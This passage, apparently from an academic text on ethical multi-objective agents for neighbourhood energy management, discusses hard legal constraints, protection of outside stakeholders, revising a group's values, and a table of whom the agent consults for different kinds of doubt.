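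Users, designers and majorities can all choose something they have no right to choose. Deschamps and colleagues say that an ethical agent should put the user's experience first, adapt as society changes, follow norms and take account of others. They acknowledge that these requirements can conflict, for example when a user's preferences are incompatible with the norms. They also discuss a proposal for an "ethics bot" that learns a person's moral preferences and applies them to that person's machines, and note that the proposal leaves out the law.

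Legal duties and basic rights should be constraints, not penalties that a large enough gain can outweigh. If the agent removes illegal actions before it compares the rest, no set of weights can lead it to choose one. For the same reason, it should remove them before it shows options to a user. Deschamps and colleagues mention shielding, a technique that enforces such constraints in agents with a single reward, and see promise in extending such methods to several objectives.

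Constraints have drawbacks. A designer has to state them precisely, and a strict rule can give the wrong answer in a case nobody foresaw. Two constraints can also conflict and leave no permitted action. The system then needs a safe fallback and a person with the authority to decide, which a resident at home usually doesn't have.

People outside the group also need protection. The neighbourhood might vote to use its hydroelectric plant in a way that harms people downstream, who have no vote. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues count everyone affected by a system as a stakeholder, and they require its objectives to cover whatever any stakeholder considers relevant. This is hard to achieve because the people downstream must be consulted when the objectives are set, long before the agent faces a particular choice. A regulator or another representative has to speak for those who can't take part, such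 as future residents.

Every owner should also be able to revise a decision. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a car whose objectives of speed, cost and comfort no longer suffice once people start to care about its environmental impact. Adding a moral value takes more work than changing a stored answer, because it requires new feedback and more training. When someone joins a group, SVSL-P needs comparisons from them before it can assign them to a cluster. A neighbourhood could review its priorities once a year and whenever many residents have moved in or out, and keep a public record of what changed.

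### Whom the agent should ask

If different people are responsible for different decisions, the agent has to determine whom to ask as well as when. Separate scores help because they show which moral values a choice affects. Suppose two permitted actions score (0.8, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.7, 0.6) on well-being, affordability and equity. The actions differ only in the household's own comfort and costs, so the agent can ask the resident. If the second action scored 0.2 on equity instead, the choice would also affect the neighbours, and the agent should follow a rule that the neighbourhood has agreed on.

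| What is in doubt | Whom to consult |
|---|---|
| A resident's own comfort against their own costs | The resident |
| One household's comfort against its neighbours' | The neighbourhood, through a rule it has agreed on in advance |
| Whether an action really respects equity | The people affected, with help from those who built the equity score |
| What an action will do to the battery or the grid | An engineer |
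| Whether a moral value is missing from the list | Everyone affected, including outsiders |
| What to do when every action breaks a constraint | The operator or another authority named beforehand |

An agent can't consult a whole neighbourhood at three in the morning, so the residents would have to settle most conflicts in advance. They could use Chaput's contexts for this and agree, for example, on how to share the local plant's electricity on cold evenings when it can't meet everyone's needs. When no agreed context fits, the agent could share the electricity equally for the time being and add the case to the agenda for the residents' next meeting. A resident could still choose to take less than their share, since that leaves the neighbours no worse off.
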